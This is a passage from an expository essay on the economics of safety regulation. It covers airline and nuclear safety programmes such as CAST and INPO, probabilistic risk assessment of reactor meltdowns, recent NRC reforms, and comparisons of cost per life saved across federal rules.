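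The worldwide decline of 7 percent a year, which adds up to 55 percent over the 11 years from 1996 to 2007, gives some idea of how much would have happened anyway. If American airlines would have matched that pace without CAST, their accident rate in 2007 was about 60 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This comparison may understate CAST's effect, because some of its measures spread abroad and improved the worldwide trend. China committed itself to 27 of them, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas received training in safer approaches and landings. The comparison may also overstate the effect, because the American figures start from an unusually bad run of accidents, which led the White House to set up its commission. Some improvement was therefore likely after 1996 whatever anyone did.

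The best evidence for crediting CAST is the kinds of accident that disappeared. The FAA reports that flying into terrain, wind shear and skipped checklists have almost vanished as causes of American airline accidents, and CAST had measures aimed at such problems. If most of the improvement had come from general progress, other kinds of accident should have fallen just as fast. But CAST started with the kinds of accident that killed the most people and then worked through most of the rest, so few kinds are left for comparison. Better cockpit equipment in new aircraft would also have reduced the accidents CAST targeted.

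Choosing safety measures from past accidents can also miss risks that caused no deaths in the period studied. CAST's slides show no deaths on American airlines from mid-air collisions between 1987 and 1996. CAST later set up a team to look at remaining risks, including collisions, but that did not prevent the 2025 collision over Washington.

### Learning from near misses

As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to study, so it began to analyse incidents as well. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safety. Airlines have much more data on incidents than on accidents, because flight recorders log every flight and crews can report their own mistakes. CAST built a shared system to search these records for risks that had not yet caused deaths.

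Crews will report mistakes only if they trust that the reports won't be used to punish them, and airlines will share the reports only if competitors and the press can't see them. CAST therefore forbids members to pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. According to a review on a London School of Economics blog, Carl Macrae's book on airline investigators covers the rules that make it easier to report errors in an industry sensitive to misconduct.

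Reports reduce risk only if airlines act on them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, compared how American airlines responded to different kinds of event. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. After near misses they improved only when there were obvious signs of serious danger, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but may be overlooking those they consider benign.

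Airlines therefore benefit from investigations they did not fund. The result for near misses is less encouraging, because if an industry learns most from accidents, nearly eliminating them removes its best source of lessons and should make each further gain harder. The airline record hasn't yet followed that pattern, since the largest worldwide gain came as late as 2008–2017. Some near misses may still be alarming enough to replace accidents as a source of lessons.

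Nuclear power has had even fewer accidents to learn from. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, examines how the industry and its regulators have learned from three major accidents and from lesser events, some of which received little public attention but yielded valuable lessons.

### INPO's inspections and the price of insurance

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the American companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, in addition to the oversight of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

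At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for up to two years, and a third were borrowed for that inspection from power companies not under review. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including preparation, two weeks on site and writing the report. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut it down.

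About 40 percent of sites received a grade of 1, and between 10 and 15 percent received a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read out every grade in a private room to the chief executives of all the companies. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot.

Sites with top INPO grades also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plant owners' mutual insurer, which covers plant damage and the cost of interruptions. In 2010 NEIL's staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. INPO now sends NEIL its evaluation reports, according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which NRC prepared with INPO. A company that left INPO would also risk losing its insurance, so membership is voluntary only formally. Because NEIL's members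 share the cost of one another's accidents, each has a reason to want the others inspected.

INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, a little under $1 million per reactor, and is now about $110 million. The budget is a small part of the programme's cost, which also includes what companies spend to earn a good grade and what the NRC spends on its own inspections.

The National Commission found a contrast in offshore oil, where the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied for the industry. One industry representative told it that the standards had come to reflect the lowest common denominator. From 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The gap can't be attributed to the institute alone, because European governments also regulated differently,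 but it suggests that the institutions around a company affect its safety. This evidence compares two groups, unlike the histories of CAST and INPO.

### Unplanned outages after Three Mile Island

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether the reforms after 1979 worked, so David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned outages, which are much more common. In an unplanned outage, a reactor stops because equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake. More than 70 percent of these outages begin with a scram, an emergency shutdown in which control rods drop into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts great stress on a plant's equipment, and every scram depends on safety systems that might fail.

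David and colleagues estimated the hazard of an outage while a reactor is running. Counting outages per year would be misleading, because a plant that is closed for repairs can't have one. They used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. Their model lets the hazard change with the time since the reactor started up, and adjusts for how recently the plant had refuelled, how long its last outage was and whether it was in its first year. It also gives each plant its own level of risk in each of three periods.

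| Period | Average run before a shutdown of any kind | Risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 days | 100 | – |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | 80 | 73–87 |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | 51 | 46–56 |

The risk fell by about half, mostly after 1985. David and colleagues take this timing as evidence that the reforms helped. A plant that is only gaining experience usually improves quickly at first and then more slowly, but these plants improved faster in their second decade. New training programmes, control rooms and inspections took years to introduce, so one would expect their effect to be delayed.

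They also point out that the improvement was concentrated in the worst plants. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The NRC and INPO would have put most pressure on the worst plants, so this pattern is consistent with that pressure having worked. But some plants probably looked bad in 1976–79 partly because of bad luck, and their records would have improved anyway.

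David and colleagues reject this explanation because the best plants did not get worse. That objection is weaker than it seems, because if every plant's underlying risk had halved while luck evened out, the worst plants would have improved a great deal and the best would have hardly changed, which is close to what happened. Luck can't explain why the average halved, but the concentration of improvement among the worst plants is only weak evidence that INPO caused the drop.

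The reforms used a lot of resources. Between 1979 and 1989 the number of training staff in the industry rose eightfold while the number of reactors rose by 66 percent, so staff per reactor rose nearly fivefold. If training caused the whole fall in outages, the elasticity would be about 0.4, similar to the figures for car safety equipment and the higher figures for road policing. The true figure for training must be lower, since plants also changed their equipment and maintenance and the NRC inspected them more.

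Some of the spending paid for itself. At the 27 plants where the risk fell significantly, the time lost to unplanned outages fell by a total of 125 days a year. This saved $48 million a year in replacement electricity, compared with INPO's entire 1985 budget of $44 million. But the savings figure doesn't subtract the companies' own spending on the reforms, and the time lost rose at the 19 plants where the risk did not change significantly.

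Outages are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a serious accident. Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants before 1979. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw hadn't caused frequent outages. So even if outages halved, the risk of a meltdown may not have.

Peer inspection could also be slow to work. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO did not help force out the company's leadership until 1988, after the plant had shut down. In 1986–91 the plant's two reactors had almost twice the average outage risk.

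American plants now perform much better than they did then, and scrams reached record lows two years running before rising in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO wants to halve consequential events, such as those caused by equipment failures and operating errors, from their 2021 level by 2030, but admits that this is "proving to be challenging". *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, attributes two decades of improvement to the companies' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and rules that focus on the largest risks. These all operated at the same plants over the same years, so the national record can't show how much INPO contributed.

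### Delegated oversight and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long relied on engineers who work for manufacturers such as Boeing to approve technical data on its behalf or recommend its approval. Few people have the necessary expertise, and manufacturers already employ many of them. In its 2011 report, the National Commission called this a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Critics blamed the FAA for, among other things, leaving too much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing. A manufacturer's engineers approve work for their own employer, which wants to sell the aircraft, whereas INPO's loaned inspectors come from other companies. The National Commission had warned that self-policing can only supplement government oversight. It cited a voluntary programme that the US Securities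 and Exchange Commission began in 2004, under which large investment banks assessed their own risks. The agency ended the programme as a failure in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed.

Both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign airlines, so the crashes don't count in the American death rate that CAST set out to reduce. The safety record of American airlines therefore showed no sign of the problem with American oversight. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020, so for about 20 months airlines could not use planes they had already bought. CAST's $540 million paid for measures that airlines could adopt while they kept flying, so its low cost per life saved doesn't show how much it costs to make a technology safer by stopping its use.

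## Estimating nuclear accident risk when accidents are rare

Because meltdowns are rare, engineers calculate their probability from the rates of the equipment failures and human errors that can lead to them, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its main result is the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor-year that a reactor's fuel suffers serious damage. The return on a safety measure is the difference between the frequency calculated with it and without it.

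### A small risk assessment

Suppose an invented reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down. The assessment starts with an initiating event, here a loss of power from the grid, which happens once in 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then start. Each fails one time in 100, and either one can run the pumps alone, so the fuel melts only if both fail:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per reactor-year

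That is one meltdown in 200,000 reactor-years. A real assessment repeats the calculation for many initiating events and adds up the results.

The multiplication is correct only if the generators fail independently, but the same bad fuel or flood may disable both. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables every generator at the plant. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 from shared causes plus about 0.00008 (0.009 × 0.009) from separate ones. The core damage frequency rises to 0.000054, almost eleven times the first estimate.

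Shared causes also change which upgrade is worth buying. The plant's owner could add a third generator of the same type, or a steam-driven pump that fails one time in 20 but shares no causes of failure with the generators.

| Safety systems | Meltdowns per million reactor-years, all failures independent | Meltdowns per million reactor-years, one generator failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 5 | 54 |
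| Three generators | 0.05 | 50 |
| Two generators and a steam-driven pump | 0.25 | 2.7 |

If all failures are independent, the third generator is the better purchase because it cuts the risk a hundredfold. If some failures share a cause, it cuts the risk by only 7 percent, while the pump cuts it by 95 percent. The estimated return on the generator therefore depends almost entirely on the one-in-ten figure, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare.

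Real safety assessments allow for shared causes of failure, but *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that they use single estimates for these causes and consider one reactor at a time, in otherwise normal surroundings. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011 disabled the cooling of several reactors at once, and three melted down. The assessments also cover only unintentional failures, not sabotage.

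### From core damage frequency to a spending decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals in 1986. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Another sets the same limit for cancer risk. Nobody can observe a change that small, so the NRC uses a core damage frequency of one per 10,000 reactor-years as a substitute.

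The NRC can always require changes that a plant needs for adequate protection of the public. For most other changes at existing plants, its backfit rule requires a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost.

The NRC assigns a dollar value to radiation dose so that it can compare safety with cost. It measures the total dose to a population in person-rem, so 1,000 people who each receive 0.01 rem receive 10 person-rem together. The NRC (2022) values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, which is a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.0 million multiplied by 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem. The previous figure of $2,000, set in 1995, was based on a VSL of $3 million and a higher cancer risk of 7.3 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. At the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, a person-rem would be worth about $8,200.

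After Fukushima, the NRC considered requiring filters on the vents of older boiling-water reactors. In an accident, operators may have to release steam to keep the containment building from bursting, and a filter traps much of the radioactive material in the steam. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a filter costs $15 million, the plant has 20 years left to run, and its core damage frequency is two in 100,000 per year. If the core melted, the filter would prevent 1 million person-rem of exposure and $10 billion of damage to land and property.

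The chance of a meltdown over the 20 years is 0.0004. On average, the filter therefore prevents 400 person-rem of radiation exposure, valued at $2.1 million, and $4 million of damage. The total benefit of $6.1 million is well below the filter's cost, even without discounting future years. Preventing that exposure avoids 0.23 deaths on average, so the net cost per life saved is about $47 million, compared with roughly $1 million for car safety equipment.

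But if the true core damage frequency is ten times higher, the benefit is $61 million, well above the filter's cost. The filter breaks even at a frequency of about one core damage event per 20,000 reactor-years. In 2013 the NRC's commissioners ordered sturdier vents but did not require filters.

### What years without an accident can show

A regulator can check an estimated core damage frequency against operating experience, but a record with no core damage only limits how high the frequency could be. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so someone who has seen no events in *n* trials can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

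Suppose 100 reactors of a new design run for ten years without a meltdown. After those 1,000 reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown per 333 reactor-years. To show that it is below one per 10,000, the owners would need 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* reports just over 20,000 reactor-years of experience for all commercial reactors in 36 countries.

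The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. A thousand reactor-years without an accident would be expected if the rate were one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, but would also occur nine times out of ten if it were one in 10,000. Such a record would therefore barely help a regulator decide about the filter. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, so experience from before a major redesign counts for less.

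### Core melts per reactor-year

Analysts disagree about how many meltdowns to count in the worldwide record. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts two major accidents, Fukushima and the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. Sornette and colleagues add Three Mile Island, and count Fukushima as either one event or three. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting estimate one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, which corresponds to four in about 14,800. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts 11.

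| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 2 | over 20,000 | 10,000 reactor-years or more |
| Sornette and colleagues | 3–5 | 10,000–15,000 | 2,000–5,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | about 4 | about 14,800 | 3,704 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| PRA for most light-water reactors | – | – | 10,000–100,000 |

The longer counts include reactors unlike those in most plants today. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* lists partial melts in gas-cooled reactors at Chapelcross in Scotland and Saint-Laurent in France, and includes events that released no radioactive material outside the plant. The PRA range is for light-water reactors, the most common kind, so the gas-cooled accidents and Chernobyl don't test it directly.

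Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the lower end of the PRA range. At one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, 15,000 reactor-years should bring 1.5 accidents on average, with about a one-in-five chance of three or more. At one per 100,000, that chance is about one in 2,000. Sornette and colleagues call the discrepancy worrying but warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. They also point out that engineers have long used PRA to compare designs and find weak points within a plant, not to predict accidents worldwide.

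Rose and Sweeting wrote in 2016 that more than one core melt could occur worldwide in the next decade, but none did. With 400 reactors, a decade amounts to 4,000 reactor-years. At their estimated rate, the chance of no accident in that time is about one in three, so the lack of accidents is only slight evidence against it. At one accident per 1,300 reactor-years, the chance is about 5 percent, which suggests that this rate, from the longest count, overstates the risk today.

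They also found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on the database. With so few accidents, their method could easily miss real learning. The risk of unplanned outages at American plants halved after Three Mile Island, but there have been too few core melts to show a similar improvement.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, object to the simple average because it treats accidents as independent events, which they say the record contradicts. They use a moving average that gives recent years more weight, and find that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the next year tenfold. Under a simple average, adding one accident to three would raise the rate by about a third.

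Given that weighting, the tenfold jump is a change in what the analyst should believe, not a sign that reactors became ten times more dangerous in March 2011. An estimate that falls during every accident-free period and jumps after each accident is also a poor basis for 20-year investments. If the NRC had applied the tenfold rise to the hypothetical plant, the filter would have failed the cost test in February 2011 and passed it in April.

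Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, show how much the gap between calculated and observed accident rates matters for a world with 400 reactors. Their figure from past events, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, implies a major accident every 25 years. Their figure from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), one in a million per reactor-year, implies one every 2,500 years.

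An analyst can combine the two kinds of evidence by treating the calculation as extra operating experience. If she trusts a PRA result of one in 10,000 as much as 10,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, she can add it to Rose and Sweeting's four meltdowns in 14,800 reactor-years. The combined rate is five in 24,800, or about one in 5,000. If her PRA result is instead one in 100,000 and she gives it the weight of 100,000 reactor-years, the combined rate is about one in 23,000. Only the first rate would justify the hypothetical filter, so the decision depends on how much she trusts the calculation.

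### Heavy-tailed losses

Sornette and colleagues study extreme nuclear accidents, such as meltdowns, by analysing them together with smaller ones. They use 99 events, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, that killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The chance that an event costs at least *S* dollars is proportional to 1/*S*^0.7. Under this power law, raising *S* tenfold cuts that chance only about fivefold, so rare giant accidents account for most of the expected loss.

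They explain the pattern with a model in which one failure sets off the next. Suppose an event costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of escalating into one that costs $10 million. The $10 million event then has a one-in-five chance of escalating to $100 million, and so on up to $100 billion. These invented numbers reproduce the exponent of 0.7. The average event costs $57 million, and more than half of that comes from the $100 billion accident, even though only one event in 3,125 escalates that far.

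In this model, halving the number of initial events halves the expected loss, while halving the chance of escalation at every step cuts it by 90 percent, to $5.5 million. Money spent on containing accidents could therefore bring a much higher return than money spent on preventing the initial failures. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of events fell by roughly 70 percent after Chernobyl, while the proportions of small and large losses did not change noticeably. They interpret this to mean that the industry became much better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing.

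The evidence that the proportions have not changed is weaker than the evidence that the rate has fallen. Splitting the record into periods left only about 25 events in each, too few to reveal a moderate improvement in containment. Sovacool drew on archives and press reports, which probably miss small events more often than large ones and so make the tail look heavier. Sornette and colleagues also conclude that calculations understate the frequency of billion-dollar events by a factor of about 100, but the calculated curve they use dates from the 1970s.

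Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette repeated the analysis with 216 events in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. They estimate that with 388 reactors in operation there is a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, which works out to one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. PRA estimates for a large early release of radioactive material range from one per 100,000 to one per million reactor-years, so the two approaches differ by a factor of about 1.2 to 30.

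A power law may even understate the largest accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), by the same researchers, presents evidence that the worst events are outliers, called dragon kings, that differ statistically from the rest. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for cost and radiation released. With so few extreme events, these tests cannot be very reliable. Cost also depends on how a government responds to an accident, so it is an imperfect measure of physical danger.

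### American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300), and the NRC issued a proposal in July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would let plant owners make a change without prior approval if they use core damage frequency to show that it raises risk no more than minimally. It would also focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks" and let renewed licences run for 40 years instead of 20.

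Under this proposal, errors in a PRA would matter more. Suppose the invented plant already has the steam-driven pump and its owner wants to retire it. If all failures are independent, retiring the pump adds fewer than five meltdowns per million reactor-years, but if some failures share causes, it adds 51. The NRC would keep its engineering rules and require owners to consider safety margins and layers of backup. These requirements should catch some of the errors.

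The NRC also proposed to drop its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the main annual limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. The agency said the requirement could add cost "without a measurable safety benefit", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The NRC still accepts that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, and it declined to name a safe dose, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

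Reducing workers' radiation dose can be worth the cost even when the health benefit is too small to measure. If 1,000 workers each receive 0.1 rem less in a year, the NRC's figures imply 0.058 fewer deaths, a benefit worth $520,000. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer in their lifetime, so roughly 400 of those workers would get it anyway, and no study could detect the difference. The reduction would still justify precautions costing $100,000 a year, but not $1 million. The dollar value per person-rem already offers a way to settle disputes over what "reasonable" meant in the old requirement.

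Another proposal would let a rule on aircraft impacts expire. That rule requires applicants to show that a reactor's core would stay cool, or its containment intact, if a large airliner hit the plant. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the NRC never quantified the benefits when it adopted the rule and now considers the cost unjustified. Those benefits would be hard to quantify because the usual PRA leaves out deliberate attacks.

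In September 2026 the NRC also proposed changing how it sets new requirements for existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The change could affect whether upgrades like the filter pass.

The NRC estimates that its July licensing proposal would save up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In November 2026 it also narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts, which it expects to save $16.1 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Neither estimate measures the change in accident risk, which will not be measurable from the accident record for a very long time.

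The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, so they accumulate fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in a decade. Suppose that loosening safety rules tripled the core damage frequency from three to nine per 100,000 reactor-years. The chance of a decade without core damage would fall only from about 97 to 91 percent. Ten years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that the old rules were wasteful.

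The reforms resemble Oregon's trooper layoffs in that a political decision changed safety effort without any change in the danger. Worker doses, emergency shutdowns and unplanned outages are frequent enough to compare before and after the reforms. Worker doses are the most promising measure, since the NRC's figures convert them directly into expected deaths. But new designs have no earlier record to compare with, and WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at existing plants.

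The NRC is losing experienced staff while it rewrites its rules, and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. If outages rise, researchers will struggle to tell whether looser rules, fewer experienced inspectors or ageing plants caused the increase.

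## Cost per life saved across many interventions

Economists can compare measures as different as air bags, highway patrols and reactor filters by their cost per life saved. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) is the best-known such comparison. It gathers published estimates for 587 American measures, including medical treatments, car and aircraft rules and pollution controls, and restates them where possible as the net cost per year of life gained. The cheapest measures save more money than they cost, and the most expensive cost more than $10 billion per life-year.

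The table gives their medians and four individual entries from *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report Tengs wrote for the think tank NCPA. Their figures are in 1993 dollars, and consumer prices have since risen about 2.2-fold.

| Measure | Cost per life-year (1993 dollars) | Cost per life-year (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 587 measures | $42,000 | $92,000 |
| Median medical measure | $19,000 | $42,000 |
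| Median injury-reduction measure | $48,000 | $106,000 |
| Median toxin control | $2.8 million | $6.2 million |
| Ban on asbestos in brake blocks | $29,000 | $64,000 |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | $6.2 million |
| Radioactive emission controls at surface uranium mines | $3.9 million | $8.6 million |
| Radioactive emission controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | $12 million |

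Rules for cars and aircraft belong to the injury-reduction group. Its median cost per year of life saved is well below the $600,000 to $800,000 at which Viscusi values a year of life, while the median for toxin control is about eight times his upper figure. The median is a poor guide to any particular rule, however. Seat belts in cars are among the most cost-effective road safety measures, but belts on school buses look very expensive because fatal school bus crashes are so rare. The two radiation entries cover routine emissions from mines and factories, not the prevention of reactor accidents.

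### Federal rules ranked by cost

John Morrall, an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had made a similar list for federal rules alone. In *A Review of the Record*, Morrall (1986) found 44 proposed, final or rejected rules with reasonably complete information on risks, costs and benefits. He started from the forecasts agencies made when considering each rule, and reduced those that looked inflated. For instance, where an agency assumed a safety rule would prevent every accident of some type, he often assumed it would prevent half. He subtracted savings such as avoided property damage from the cost, counted 50 hospital stays or two permanent disabilities as one death, and discounted both costs and benefits at 10 percent a year.

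The results are therefore adjusted forecasts, which may differ from what the rules achieved. The forecast for steering columns was 1,300 lives saved a year. Kahane later estimated that they saved 2,407 lives in 2012, when Americans drove much more.

The next table lists the final rules on cars, aircraft and radiation from Morrall's figures, as given in *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, with costs multiplied by 3.1 to convert 1984 dollars to 2025 dollars. The last column gives the average cost per life saved for each rule combined with all the cheaper ones above it.

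| Rule | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved | Average cost per life so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering columns (NHTSA, 1967) | 1,300 | $0.31 million | $0.31 million |
| Aircraft cabin fire protection (FAA, 1985) | 15 | $0.62 million | $0.31 million |
| Air bags or automatic belts (NHTSA, 1984) | 1,850 | $0.93 million | $0.67 million |
| Car fuel systems (NHTSA, 1975) | 400 | $0.93 million | $0.70 million |
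| Fire-resistant aircraft seat cushions (FAA, 1984) | 37 | $1.9 million | $0.71 million |
| Emergency floor lighting in aircraft (FAA, 1984) | 5 | $2.2 million | $0.72 million |
| Stronger car side doors (NHTSA, 1970) | 480 | $4.0 million | $1.11 million |
| Radioactive emissions from uranium mines (EPA, 1984) | 1.1 | $21 million | $1.11 million |
| Waste at inactive uranium mills (EPA, 1983) | 2.1 | $86 million | $1.15 million |
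| Waste at active uranium mills (EPA, 1983) | 2.1 | $164 million | $1.24 million |

The ten rules cost an average of about $1 million per life saved, close to NHTSA's figure for car safety equipment. The last three rules together cost about $550 million a year and save about five lives, but they barely change the average because the car rules save thousands. Another $1 billion would save about 250 lives at the side-door rule's cost per life, and about six at the cost per life of the last rule on the list.

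The aviation rules address some of the smallest risks on Morrall's list. Before the floor lighting rule, a passenger's yearly chance of dying in the kind of accident it addresses was about 2 in 100 million. All three rules still cost little per life saved, so a measure that addresses a tiny risk can be good value. Its value depends on its cost relative to the total risk it removes across everyone exposed.

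Across his whole list, Morrall found a median cost per life saved of $500,000 for safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules, in 1984 dollars. He attributes much of the difference to the law. Safety statutes require "reasonable" or "practicable" measures, while several health statutes require near-absolute protection, which pushes agencies well into diminishing returns.

An average can also hide differences within a single rule. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed limits on explosive grain dust, most of the lives it expected to save were at large export elevators, and most of the costs fell on small country ones. Morrall's figure for that rule averages both, so it hides how few lives the money spent on small elevators would save.

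### The supply curve of safety

Ranking safety measures from lowest to highest cost per year of life saved, and adding up the years they save, gives a supply curve of safety. A planner who follows it starts with measures that pay for themselves, such as doctors advising pregnant women to stop smoking, and moves to the next measure once each is fully used. The cheapest measures can often save only a limited number of years. Screening every black newborn in the United States for sickle cell disease would add 961 years of life annually at $236 each, but the program could not expand further once every newborn was screened.

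Tengs and John Graham estimated how many more years of life the country could have saved by choosing different measures. They had national figures for 185 of the 587 measures and asked experts how widely each was used. Each year, these 185 measures together cost $21.4 billion and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1,230,000.

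In the second case, the average cost is about $17,000 per life-year, but according to NCPA the last measure the planner funds costs $600,000 per life-year, roughly 35 times as much. That is $1.3 million in 2025 prices, well above Viscusi's value for a life-year. Even a planner who funded the most cost-effective measures first would therefore have done better to stop before using up the budget.

The $21.4 billion actually spent averaged about $36,000 per life-year, but it had no single marginal cost because nobody funded measures in order of cost-effectiveness. An extra dollar might have gone to sickle cell screening or to a phosphorus plant. A modeller who takes an average return from real programmes and reduces it to allow for diminishing returns is assuming that officials funded the most cost-effective measures first.

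The choice of measures can matter as much as the amount of money. Life-years saved could roughly double with no extra spending, and a model that tracked only spending would show this as a reduction in risk at no cost. A government could also double its budget, spend the increase on measures like the uranium rules, and see almost no change. As with police patrols, an elasticity estimated from budgets depends on how well the money is spent.

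The gain from ranking measures better depends on which measures are compared. Tengs tested this on just ten measures with a combined budget of $210 million. The existing pattern of spending saved 7,645 life-years, and funding measures in order of cost-effectiveness saved 9,325, a gain of 22 percent. Funding the measures that affected the most people saved nearly as many, 8,999.

Tengs and Graham also put the loss from the existing pattern of spending at 60,200 lives a year, a figure that became famous. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion a year less. That saving exceeds the total cost of the measures, which is possible only because some of the neglected ones save more money than they cost.

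Graham called the loss "statistical murder" in testimony to Congress. The study gives little support to those who cited the 60,200 figure as an indictment of government regulation, because more than half of the potential gain was in medicine and less than 2 percent came from reallocating money within the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Tengs later said that the two papers were not an analysis of the regulatory system.

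### Heinzerling's criticisms

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, became the main critic of these lists. Her *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998) traced the common belief that regulators spend billions to save a single life largely to Morrall's table. Her *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) then addressed the work of Tengs and Graham.

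Her most damaging point is about rules that never took effect. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Yet Tengs had told the Senate that the study assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185, so it must have counted at least 59 controls that EPA never imposed as at least partly in use. The money that Tengs and Graham moved from those controls to better programmes may therefore never have been spent on the controls.

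*A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (Tengs, 2002) answered her point by point. Judging by Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), the defence on this point was that experts had concluded that some firms adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling finds it hard to believe that firms would volunteer for measures costing millions of dollars per life, and complains that neither author would tell her which controls they had counted, or to what extent. Without that information, it isn't possible to work out how much of the 60,200 would remain.

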